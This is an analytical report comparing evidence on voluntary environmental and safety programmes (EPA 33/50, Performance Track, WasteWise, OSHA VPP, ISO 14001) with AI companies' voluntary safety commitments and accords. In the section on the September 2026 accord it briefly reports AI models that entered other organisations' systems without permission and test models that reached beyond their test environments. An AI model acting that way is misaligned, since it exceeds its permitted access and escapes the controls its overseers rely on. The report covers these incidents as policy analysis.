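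Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as size and past pollution. Managers' enthusiasm is harder to measure, and it might lead a firm both to join a programme and to cut pollution. Many studies therefore estimate how likely each firm was to join, then use that estimate to correct the comparison between members and non-members. The correction is most reliable when researchers can find a factor that affects whether a firm joins but has no other effect on its performance, and few such factors exist.

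### Were 33/50 members already cutting?

Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon's 1999 study is the best-known evidence that 33/50 worked. As Potoski and Prakash summarise it, releases of the targeted chemicals fell significantly after companies joined.

Later studies were less favourable. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2006) excluded the two of the seventeen chemicals that the Clean Air Act was already phasing out because they damage the ozone layer, and found no reduction attributable to the programme in several major industries. Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna (2007; not the Khanna of the earlier study) concluded that members' releases were following a downward trend that did not depend on the programme. EPA's 1988 baseline had hidden this problem, because cuts made before 33/50 existed counted towards its goals.

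If the later studies are right, many members promised something they were going to do anyway, so the promise added almost nothing to their costs. Even a small hope of goodwill from EPA would have been reason enough to join by sending a short letter. That motive fits Innes and Sam's finding that companies in trouble with regulators were more likely to join. But a wish for recognition could also explain why companies made such a promise, so the emissions record doesn't help much in choosing between the regulatory and reputational explanations.

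It also does not show that threats were ineffective, because the downward trend may be partly a response to the rules EPA had announced before the launch.

### Performance Track's "top performers"

In its final report on Performance Track, EPA said members had cut their water use by 2.87 billion gallons and their greenhouse gas emissions by about 367,000 tonnes. Members had reported these results themselves, and EPA could not say how much they would have cut without the programme. A lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council had warned the agency about this problem in 2005. In 2007, the EPA Office of Inspector General found that Performance Track had no measures to show whether it was achieving its intended results.

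Coglianese and Nash report that the inspector general also looked at a random sample of members and found that only two of the thirty assessed had met all their commitments over a three-year term. EPA replied that these were "stretch goals" and that the members studied had met more than half of their commitments, which it called a significant success. Both figures can be true. If each plant makes four commitments and has an even chance of meeting each one, about one plant in sixteen will meet all four, or roughly two in thirty.

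Members did somewhat better when compared with their industries. Of 27 with suitable data, 22 released less toxic pollution than the average for their sector. But a few very dirty plants can pull up a sector's average, so an ordinary plant may well release less than that. On legal compliance, 22 of 35 members did better than their sector's average and 13 did worse, which is a poor result for a programme that required a good compliance record.

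EPA admitted the cleaner applicants to Performance Track, at least by weight of chemicals released. Fei Yu found that admitted plants released less than those that were rejected or withdrew, by about three million pounds on average in two of her three models. But her data ran from 1988 to 2002 and Performance Track opened only in 2000, so the gap mostly shows how much the plants released before the programme began. She found no clear difference when she weighted the chemicals by risk or looked at water pollution.

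None of this compares members with similar plants that never applied. EPA couldn't make that comparison either, because it collected data only from applicants. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton found that members posed a slightly higher risk to public health than the average plant reporting toxic releases, but that may be because members were larger or in dirtier industries. In the study of ten matched plants, toxic releases fell at all five members and at four of the five non-members. Coglianese and Nash conclude that members were decent environmental performers, but that there is no evidence they systematically outperformed similar plants.

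The missed commitments could come from plants that were trying hard or from plants that weren't. EPA let each plant choose its own goals and never defined how ambitious they had to be. It gave recognition on admission, three years before anyone could tell whether the plant had met its goals, and it mostly removed members for failing to send in a report, not for reporting poor results. An ambitious promise therefore helped an application and carried little risk, so even a manager who cared only about recognition had reason to set goals the plant might miss.

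### Deaths and injuries at OSHA's star sites

OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) are a better test in one respect, because a site can join only if its injury rates are below an industry benchmark. Coglianese and Nash report that GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) found that 12 per cent of member sites had at least one three-year injury or illness rate above their industry's average.

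Four years later the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) reported similar problems.

| Finding, out of 1,834 member sites | Sites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Injury rates above the industry average for the latest three years | 108 | 6% |
| Injury rates above the average for the latest two years only | 49 | 3% |
| Cited for serious violations after a death, severe injury, complaint or referral | 79 | 4% |

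Of the 79 sites that OSHA had cited, 55 stayed in the programme with no change in status. OSHA's rules also let a site with high injury rates remain for up to six years. The agency waited three or four years to confirm the high rates, then gave the site two more to bring them down. OSHA replied that injury rates are only one of several factors it considers, and that a site with above-average rates isn't necessarily failing to protect its workers.

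A site's injury rate can rise above the industry average without the site becoming any more dangerous. Suppose a site's true risk is exactly average for its industry, which means about nine injuries every three years. If it applies after a lucky three years with only six, it gets in. Over the next three years it will probably have about nine again, and sometimes eleven or twelve. Because OSHA picks sites partly on recent luck, some will always have worse records after they join. The 12 per cent figure therefore isn't evidence that membership makes sites careless, but it does show that sites can keep the recognition and the exemption from routine inspections when they no longer have the injury record that earned them.

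Between 2003 and 2008, 32 workers died at member sites. GAO reviewed OSHA's programme files for the 30 sites involved and found no record of any response by the programme's regional staff. Coglianese and Nash report that 17 of the sites remained members. One of those 17 had three separate fatal accidents. Another received ten citations connected with a death, including seven for serious violations and one for discrepancies in its injury records.

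These numbers don't show whether member sites are more or less dangerous than other workplaces, because nobody has compared them with the number of people working at similar sites outside the programme. OSHA hired the polling company Gallup to find out whether VPP reduced injuries, but Gallup studied only members, and GAO judged the results neither reliable nor valid.

The injury rates may be wrong. The inspector general's auditors compared the rates in 63 of OSHA's site evaluations with the employers' annual reports, and 38 differed by more than half. The auditors chose which evaluations to check, so the true error rate could be lower. Still, a site's membership depends on injuries that its own staff record, and a manager who cares mainly about the flag has reason to leave injuries out of the record, which is cheaper than preventing them.

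OSHA tightened a rule in May 2013 and must now mark a site as inactive within ten days, including on its public website, when a death or catastrophe there leads to an inspection. Eight sites had that label in December 2015.

### ISO 14001 and the law

The most encouraging result comes from ISO 14001, a private standard. Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American facilities that regulators classed as major sources of air pollution, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which each facility was breaking clean air rules.

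Certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for uncertified facilities. After adjusting for past compliance, inspections, size and self-selection into certification, Potoski and Prakash estimated that certification reduced the time out of compliance by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

The larger figure can only be right if certified facilities would have broken the rules 18 or 19 per cent of the time without certification. That is possible, because facilities that had spent about half of 1995 and 1996 out of compliance were more likely to get certified than those with perfect or very poor records, and so were those that inspectors visited more often.

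But the adjustment relies partly on an assumption that a plant's emissions affect its compliance only by changing how likely it is to seek a certificate. Potoski and Prakash defend this on the grounds that air rules mostly specify equipment and procedures rather than quantities. A plant with large emissions probably has more equipment to maintain and more procedures to follow, though, and so more ways to break a rule. Potoski and Prakash report that the result doesn't depend on this assumption, and that simpler methods also favour certified plants. Timing is another weakness, because a facility certified in late 2001 counts as certified for the whole two years, even though some of its good conduct came before the certificate.

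If the improvement in compliance is real, it is evidence against the idea that plants wanted only a certificate to display. ISO 14001 requires a commitment to obey the law, but a plant can keep its certificate without showing that its compliance has improved. Plants could still have improved to impress regulators, who can see violations and who recognised the standard when Potoski and Prakash interviewed them. The study did not measure pollution, so it doesn't show that certified plants pollute less.

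### Members who never reported

Delmas and Keller (2005), in *Free riding in voluntary environmental programs*, asked members of EPA's WasteWise programme why they had joined and then looked at what they did. Members had to register, set goals and report their progress every year. Joining was free, and members could advertise their membership whether or not they reported. Only about 150 reported in 1999, which Delmas and Keller put at roughly 20 per cent, though it is nearer 16 per cent of the 947 members on EPA's list that December. EPA had never dropped a member for failing to report.

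The researchers sent a questionnaire to all 947 members and got 106 replies. About 60 per cent of respondents said they were reporting to EPA, so the sample leans heavily towards conscientious members. When they checked the answers against EPA's records, the researchers found only one false claim.

| Reason for joining, or other trait | Link with reporting to EPA |
|---|---|
| Better relations with EPA, and learning to cut waste | More likely to report |
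| Joining cost nothing | Less likely |
| Promoting the effort to staff and the community | No clear link |
| Saving money | No clear link |
| Support from the chief executive or president | More likely |
| Already in a local or state waste programme | Less likely |

This is close to what we would expect if firms do what the people they want to impress can check. EPA knew which members had reported, and members who wanted to please it tended to report. Members who wanted to impress their neighbours, who had no easy way to find out, were no more likely to report than anyone else. Firms also didn't need to report in order to save money.

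The study can't separate a wish for EPA's goodwill from a wish to learn, because members answered the two questions so similarly that Delmas and Keller combined them. It also has the same hindsight problem as the Performance Track surveys. Filing a report is only paperwork, and some members that didn't file one may have cut a great deal of waste, perhaps including those already working with a local programme.

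Delmas and Keller also conclude that late joiners were more likely to free-ride, and suggest that newcomers learned that nobody enforced the rules. However, among the organisations that joined between 1995 and 1999, only those that joined in 1999 were clearly less likely to report than the first members. The survey went out that December, when many of them would have belonged for less than a year and may not yet have had a report due.

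Evidence from electric utilities supports the idea. In the 1990s the US Department of Energy and the industry set up Climate Challenge, in which utilities promised to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. An early study, which Potoski and Prakash cite, found that participants cut carbon dioxide no more than other utilities. Magali Delmas and Maria Montes-Sancho (2010) later separated participants by when they had joined and found that early joiners had cut their emissions more than non-participants, but late joiners had not. The early joiners had also been under more political pressure.

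So an average for all members can hide differences between two groups that joined for different reasons. The early utilities may have needed the programme to look credible, because they had the most to lose from a new law. Once the programme had a good reputation, latecomers could benefit from it with very little effort. But the timing doesn't prove motive, because the first to join may just have been the utilities that found cuts cheapest.

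### What outside checks change

WasteWise and Performance Track both asked members for an annual report, but EPA enforced this only in Performance Track. This modest sanction may explain much of the difference in how many reports the two programmes received, although Performance Track also screened applicants and so started with more diligent members. But the sanction worked only for what EPA could check. EPA could easily tell whether a report had arrived, but had much less idea whether its contents were true or its goals worthwhile.

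An outside auditor can look deeper. EPA added the audit requirement to Performance Track after finding deficiencies in management systems that no outsider had checked. Managers and regulators repeatedly told Potoski and Prakash that outside audits stop certified firms from shirking. Potoski and Prakash conjecture that this may explain why ISO 14001 seemed to work when Responsible Care, which then had no such audits, did not. But their study measured legal compliance while the Responsible Care study measured pollution, so the results might have differed less if both studies had used the same measure. Coglianese and Nash also cite research that casts doubt on whether outside certification makes much difference.

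OSHA's experience shows that inspection alone is not enough. Its review teams spend days at each site, which is more scrutiny than any of the EPA programmes here gave their members, but the agency rarely acted on evidence of problems. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found that 127 sites were at least six months overdue for review, even after corrections to OSHA's records. OSHA was trying to enlarge the programme for much of this period, so each expulsion would have set back its target.

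Publicity might be a cheaper sanction. Delmas and Keller suggest that programmes publish which members have kept their promises. A firm that joined to impress its neighbours would then have to report in order to impress them. Delmas and Keller are less sure about charging a fee, because a firm that values the programme's name enough might pay and still do nothing.

Stricter rules would drive some members away, and Delmas and Keller accept that a programme may have to tolerate some free-riding if it wants a broad membership. How much a programme would lose if those members left depends on what they were contributing. In 1999 about four-fifths of WasteWise's members sent EPA no report, so EPA could have removed them without losing any reports, although some of them were presumably cutting their waste without reporting it.

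## Why have AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments, and why have some refused?

Since 2023, governments have invited AI companies to promise safety measures but have seldom checked the results, an arrangement similar to WasteWise. The main invitations went to frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. There are too few of these companies for the statistical methods that researchers used to study 33/50. But the same companies have received several different offers, so we can compare what each one accepted with what it turned down.

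| Commitment | What companies promise | What they gain | Who checks | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Test models before release, guard unreleased ones against theft, report what they can and can't do, find ways to label AI-made content | Recognition from the president | Nobody | 7 companies, later 16 |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | Publish a safety framework that defines intolerable risks, and hold back any model whose risks they can't keep below that level | Recognition at an international summit | Nobody officially, though anyone can read the frameworks | 16 companies, later 20 |
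| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | Document their models, have a copyright policy and, for the most advanced models, manage severe risks | An accepted way to show that they obey a binding law | The European Commission's AI Office | 21 companies in full, xAI in part |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Run internal controls, check them with an internal team and an outside auditor, and report to a board committee | Recognition from the president | An auditor that each company hires, and its own board | 6 companies |

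### Easy to sign

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, were the first to sign the White House's voluntary AI commitments. Eight more, including IBM, Adobe and Nvidia, joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in 2024. According to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*, a company that broke its commitments would face no punishment.

The next table shows which commitments the best-known American companies signed.

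| Company | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | EU code | White House 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | Joined later | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | One chapter of three | Yes |

A company that didn't sign a commitment didn't necessarily refuse to. xAI was only a few months old in July 2023, and Amazon and Microsoft needed an invitation to sign at a White House meeting. The clearest refusals are Meta's and xAI's, and both concern the EU code, the only one of the four commitments backed by a binding law.

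All four AI commitments score 1 for entry stringency on the three-point scale that Coglianese and Nash used for EPA's programmes, because a company only has to sign. Even to join the EU code, a senior executive just fills in a form and emails it to the Commission. Most of the work comes after signing, so the table below adds a second score for that work.

| Commitment | Entry stringency | Stringency including later demands | Reward |
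|---|---|---|---|
| White House 2023 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Seoul 2024 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| EU code | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| White House 2026 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Only the first column follows fairly directly from the rules that Coglianese and Nash used. A strict scorer would give the White House and Seoul commitments only a 1 for rewards, because they came with little or no technical advice. A 2 seems fairer, though, because praise from a president reaches far more people than a listing on EPA's website.

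The EU code offers a large reward and, if only its entry requirements are counted, easy admission. Coglianese and Nash found this combination in none of EPA's programmes. The Commission waives no rules for signatories and can still fine them, so it takes less risk than EPA did and can let any eligible company sign.

If we also count later demands, the largest reward again goes to the companies that accept the heaviest duties, which are those in the EU code. More leading American developers have declined that code, in whole or in part, than any of the other three offers. But it also has the most signatories, partly because small European developers can sign it and nobody needs an invitation. These four cases are too few and too different to test the participation paradox.

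### A reward with a law behind it

The EU's AI Act is binding law. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it and to have a policy for obeying copyright law. Article 55 adds duties for the most advanced models, such as assessing and reducing severe risks. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* explains that these duties have applied since August 2025, but that enforcement was due to begin only in August 2026. The Commission can now fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

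The Act describes these duties in general terms, so a company can't easily tell how much testing or paperwork is enough. The code sets this out in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission and a board of national representatives then confirmed that a company may use it to show compliance with both articles (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*).

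According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will concentrate on whether companies that sign the code follow it. Companies that don't sign must devise their own measures, report them to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code's measures one by one. So even a company that rejects the code may have to study it closely. The AI Office may also send non-signatories more requests for information and for access to test their models, because it knows less about what they are doing.

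This is a strictly regulatory benefit, and a larger one than anything EPA offered in Performance Track. A company with worldwide sales of $50 billion faces a maximum fine of $1.5 billion. If signing cut the yearly chance of that fine by a tenth of a percentage point, it would be worth $1.5 million a year, over a thousand times what EPA's paperwork relief was worth to a plant. The reduction in risk is an assumption, and the Commission might never impose the maximum fine, but with penalties this large, even an unreliable benefit can matter.

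Under the Act, only companies that follow official European technical standards are automatically presumed to comply, so signing the code doesn't make a company immune from enforcement. But the Act does require the Commission to take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. The Commission also promised that if new signatories hadn't carried out every commitment at once, the AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith and help them catch up. Signatories may withdraw at any time.

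Signing also brings a closer relationship with the regulator. Most signatories have joined a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code consistently. Members can hear how officials interpret ambiguous clauses and argue for different interpretations. Managers at Performance Track plants valued similar access to EPA, although far less money depended on it.

The code is an unusual voluntary programme because much of it describes one way of doing what the Act already requires. If it contained nothing else, following it would add almost no cost for a company that intended to obey the law, and signing would be an easy decision. Meta and the Commission disagree about whether the code goes beyond the Act.

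### What signatories said about the code

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google announced in July 2025 that they would sign the code, just before the duties took effect. Anthropic said the code promoted transparency, safety and accountability, which it had long supported. OpenAI presented its signature as part of a commitment to provide capable and secure AI to Europeans. None of the three companies gave lighter enforcement as the main reason for signing.

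Google was less enthusiastic. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, hoped the code would help Europeans get access to good AI tools, but he worried that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. He also objected to anything that departed from existing copyright law or exposed trade secrets.

These are the reasons companies chose to publish, and they resemble the environmental leadership that plant managers cited in surveys. Google's statement is the most informative, because a company that wanted only to look responsible had little reason to criticise the terms while accepting them. Google probably thought that signing would be less trouble than proving its compliance another way. That inference fits how the European Commission advertised the code, which was mainly as a source of predictability and less administrative work.

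The timing of signatures doesn't help to separate regulatory from reputational motives. The Commission asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began. Companies that wanted regulatory relief or a place on the first public list would all have signed by then.

### Why Meta refused and xAI signed one chapter

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that Europe was heading in the wrong direction on AI, that the code left developers with legal uncertainties, and that some of its measures went far beyond the AI Act. His second complaint contradicts the Commission, which offers the code as a way to gain legal certainty.

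Meta still has to obey the Act even though it refused to sign the code. By refusing, it gave up one way of showing compliance and accepted that the AI Office may ask it more questions. If its stated reason is sincere, Meta expected the burden of the code's extra demands to outweigh the relief it offered, the same calculation that kept many firms out of EPA's programmes.

But an objection to the terms can't be the whole explanation, since Google had similar objections and signed. Meta may have expected more difficulty complying than Google did, because it has released many of its models for anyone to download, and a developer has little control over a model after that. However, the French company Mistral does the same with many of its models, and it signed the code in full. Meta may also have thought it had more to gain from a public fight with the Commission, with which it already had several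 disputes, but this is speculation.

Meta doesn't reject European codes on principle. In July 2026 it signed the providers' section of a code on labelling AI-generated content, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. Like the code for general-purpose models, that code helps companies comply with the AI Act. If Meta had softened towards the Commission as enforcement approached, it could also have signed the general-purpose code, which has no deadline for signing. But in September 2026 it was still missing from the list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its objection therefore seems to be to the content of the general-purpose code, as it said.

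xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code would do great harm to innovation and that the copyright rules were an overreach. As a result it gets the code's benefits only for its duties on severe risks, and must show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

xAI's decision to sign only one of the three chapters is useful evidence because signing each chapter brings a separate reward. xAI would have signed all three if it had valued the Commission's goodwill most, and it need not have signed any if it cared nothing for regulatory relief or for having its name on the list. It signed the chapter that matched promises it had already made at Seoul and rejected the one that could affect what it uses to train its models. It seems to have decided on each chapter by how burdensome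 the promised action would be, though we have only xAI's own account of its reasons.

Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, all large Chinese developers, had also not signed the code as of January 2026, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They may have objected to the terms, expected to earn little in Europe, or doubted that the Commission would pursue them. The lack of a signature alone doesn't show which of these reasons applied.

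### California's offer

California passed two laws on AI audits in September 2026, and neither gives AI companies much reason to volunteer. SB 813 creates approved assessors called independent verification organisations. The state must decide by January 2028 how to choose them, after considering their technical skill and independence from the companies they assess. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, said that California was acting because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess the risks (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

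The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any developer to have an audit. Its only possible legal advantage for a developer is in lawsuits over harm from an AI system, where having had an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

This is far weaker than a legal shield, because a developer could cite the audit as evidence that it had taken care and the court could still find against it. Many courts would probably have considered that evidence anyway. An audit could also hurt the developer by showing that it knew about a weakness and did nothing.

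The companion law, AB 1405, makes that risk more concrete. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Their reports must describe each deficiency, suggest remedies where appropriate, and say whether the company has followed its own safety rules within the scope of the audit. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) places duties on auditors and gives no legal advantage to the companies they examine. The law may make an honest audit easier to recognise, which would help a careful company's reputation, but it could also make audits more expensive.

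The state also withholds recognition. Under SB 813, officials must publish a notice that their standards are not an endorsement of any AI system, and AB 1405 has a similar disclaimer about auditors. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 would have had a commission write both minimum standards and advanced ones for systems that substantially exceeded the legal minimum. Meeting an advanced standard might have distinguished a company, as Star status does in OSHA's programme. Under the final law, a company that volunteers for an audit has to rely on customers, insurers or investors who value the result for most of its reward.

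### The accord of September 2026

President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and that day he told federal agencies to use it. OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman, xAI sent Elon Musk, and the other four companies sent their chief executives.

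Under the accord, each company should monitor its models during training and use for risks including cyber attacks and biological or chemical weapons. An internal team and then an outside auditor should check that the company's controls work, and an independent board committee should make sure any problems are fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards.

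Club theory suggests that without a common standard, when each company picks its own auditor and tests, the public can't tell a demanding audit from an easy one, and the more careful companies get no extra credit. Signing the accord also hardly sets a company apart from its rivals, since all the best-known American developers of frontier models except Amazon and Microsoft signed. The accord would help each company mainly by improving the whole industry's reputation, much as Responsible Care was meant to do for chemical makers.

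The industry needed that help. The accord calls for companies to ensure their models don't hack computer systems or access them in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links this provision to disclosures by three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had reported test models that reached beyond their test environments. The White House held the meeting to address Americans' fears about AI, at a time when many communities were opposing the industry's new data centres (NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026)).

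The timing of the commitments resembles that of the chemical companies' promises in the 1980s and is some of the better evidence that reputation mattered. But the same incidents also made new laws more likely, so a company that feared regulation had just as much reason to sign in September 2026.

The terms became firmer in December, when officials met representatives of the signatories, with SpaceX attending for its subsidiary xAI. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date. The companies didn't know these dates when they signed, so the dates can't explain why they did. All six were represented at the December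 meeting, which suggests they still took the accord seriously, although staying away would have been embarrassing.

### What they said and what critics inferred

Companies have given three kinds of reason for signing the White House's commitments. One is their reputation with the public. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended (Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

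Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that "the technology has very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion, and he did not claim that the accord was enough.

The third reason companies sign is to influence future law. When OpenAI signed the 2023 commitments, its head of global affairs, Anna Makanju, noted that governments around the world were considering new laws and said the commitments would contribute concrete practices to that discussion. Most electric utilities in Delmas and Toffel's survey gave a similar answer. Makanju didn't say that OpenAI wanted to prevent a law, and a company can try to influence a law to make it better, weaker, or harder on its rivals.

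Critics suspect the last of these. *Incumbent Advantage*, a blog article from AI Central, argues that the accord cost its signatories almost nothing because they already had all four layers of control. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to "codify these steps into laws and regulations". If that happens, the article argues, the six companies will have helped write rules they already meet, while smaller competitors will have to pay to catch up. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has also described the companies' safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors.

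The accord probably required a little extra work or spending from most signatories, so the claim about cost goes too far. NEPM reports only that companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised to. The December meeting would also have had little reason to set a deadline for getting a suitable auditor and internal team if every signatory had already had them.

AI Central also writes that the six companies had spent September demanding binding federal oversight, but its only examples are Anthropic, which wanted slower development and outside evaluators working inside the companies, and OpenAI, which dropped its opposition to California safety bills. Nvidia in particular has little reason to want a law that shuts out small developers, since it sells them chips. Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for more than the accord contains. This counts somewhat against the idea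 that they wanted only rules they already met, though a company risks little by asking for a strict law that may never pass.

Other critics focused more on results than motives. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that anyone should put "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, thought that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the harm. They may be right, but a weak agreement doesn't prove that the companies had cynical motives. A company that sincerely wanted to reduce risk could have signed one because there was no better agreement to sign.

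This evidence is weaker than the evidence on Performance Track. The stated reasons come from announcements and remarks to reporters, where executives have a strong incentive to sound responsible, and the inferred reasons come from people most of whom already distrusted the companies. A confidential survey of the managers who took part in the decisions would be more informative, particularly if it included companies that didn't sign. But with so few companies, respondents might reasonably doubt that their answers would stay anonymous.

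### Bargaining with six firms

The bargaining model fits the AI industry better than it fit Performance Track, because a single frontier company might affect how likely a law is to pass.

Suppose a strict law would cost each of six companies $300 million, complying with a voluntary accord would cost each $10 million, and the chance of the law falls by 30 percentage points if all six sign. If each signature contributes equally, it lowers the chance by 5 points, which saves the signer an expected $15 million, more than the $10 million cost of complying. If the president would abandon the accord unless all six signed, each signature would be worth the full 30 points, or $90 million, because a company that refused would end the accord and couldn't free-ride on the others.

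A much smaller threat of legislation is enough to make a cheap accord worth signing. If most of the controls already exist and the rest cost only $2 million, signing pays as long as it lowers the chance of the law by two-thirds of a percentage point. We can therefore infer very little from a signature about how much the company fears a law. We can also infer little about its other motives, since a small gain in public confidence would cover the cost too.

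The model also assumes that the government offering the deal can hold off regulation, which was doubtful in both White House agreements. The 2023 commitments were to last until regulations covered much the same issues, so companies signed knowing that rules might follow. Within about three months, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. In 2026, Trump already opposed new AI safety rules, so he could offer companies little by promising not to regulate, and he couldn't promise that California, Congress or the FTC would do nothing. The FTC disclosed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others the day after the signing.

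The accord might still help companies in those other places, because politicians who oppose a law can cite the accord as an alternative. That effect would be hard to measure, and smaller than if the White House had threatened a law and then agreed to drop it.

Companies that want a law can also gain by signing. Suppose new rules would be worth $100 million to one company because its rivals would struggle to meet them, and the accord raises the chance of those rules from 20 to 25 per cent. Signing is then worth an expected $5 million to that company. The accord's sentence about future laws could appeal both to this company and to one that hopes the accord will make a law unnecessary, so the six signatories may have had different aims.

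A government can also threaten one company without passing a law. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026, which forced the company to remove them from public access. An executive order that month set up a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. The order did not compel companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). But any company that had seen what happened to Anthropic had a reason to cooperate, whatever its competitors did.

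The administration finished the framework in August and reportedly decided not to publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, objected that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work" (Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026)). The secrecy also makes the framework an unusually good test of why companies join, because people can't give a company much credit for meeting terms they have never seen. A company that takes part probably wants the government's trust or fears what the government might do to its next model.

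## What do kept and abandoned AI commitments say about motive?

Because signing costs an AI company so little, whether it went on to keep its promises is better evidence of what it wanted.

### Scoring the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the sixteen companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They turned the eight commitments into thirty yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company tests its models for every kind of risk on the White House's list. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 answers. They would have agreed on about half by chance, so many of the questions left room for judgement. The whole team resolved disagreements by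 discussion.

The average score was 53 per cent, and company scores ranged from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI. Scores also varied widely between promises.

| Part of the commitments | Companies with public evidence of keeping it (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| Say what their models should not be used for | 15 |
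| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
| Test for every kind of risk on the list | 2 |
| Have a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Overall, the companies did worst on their commitment to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Eleven companies scored zero on it. The study's summary gives an average score of 17 per cent, while its results section gives 22.9 per cent. The second figure can't be right, because with eleven zeros and no company above two-thirds, the average could be at most 21 per cent.

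Companies scored highest, at 92 per cent, on the promise to label AI-made sound and images. This score is inflated because companies that make neither usually got full marks. The eight that do make them averaged 84 per cent.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69 per cent on average, against 45 per cent for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues doubt that two extra months explain the gap, and suggest that the commitments were closer to the first group's existing business practices. But six of those seven belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading developers, and those six scored highest. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, below the later group's average. The gap may therefore have more to do with being a large frontier developer, with plenty of staff to test models and write reports, than with signing early.

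### Testing the explanations against the scores

If companies sign for their reputation, they should keep the promises that outsiders can see. The scores fit this prediction, since every company reports what its models can do and few show that they protect their model weights. But the researchers counted only what companies disclosed, so the scores would favour visible promises whatever the companies' motives. A company that protected its weights well but disclosed nothing about it, perhaps for security reasons, would have scored zero.

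The companies' promise to reward outsiders who find flaws in their systems is a fairer test, because such an offer is useless unless people know about it. Yet the average score on this promise was only 34 per cent, and half the companies scored zero. This counts against the simplest reputational explanation, but a company that cares about its image could still have a reason to avoid these rewards, since it would be paying strangers to find embarrassing faults.

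The scores fit better with the explanation that companies kept the promises that were easiest to keep. Companies have a commercial reason to report what their models can do, and every company earned the point for joining a forum by belonging to a single government-run consortium. The promises with the fewest points tend to require companies to do new work or let outsiders see something sensitive. However, nobody scored the same companies before July 2023, so we can't tell which practices were already in place. Studies of 33/50 had the same problem until researchers looked at what members had been doing before the programme began.

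If companies keep their commitments because they fear a new law, they should make less effort when that law becomes less likely. A single set of scores can't show a decline in effort, and this set ends before President Trump rescinded President Biden's order on AI safety.

### Who published a safety framework

Anyone can make a cruder check on the Seoul commitments of May 2024 by seeing whether a signatory has published a safety framework. Signatories had until a summit in France in early 2025 to publish frameworks with their risk thresholds, according to the law firm Freshfields.

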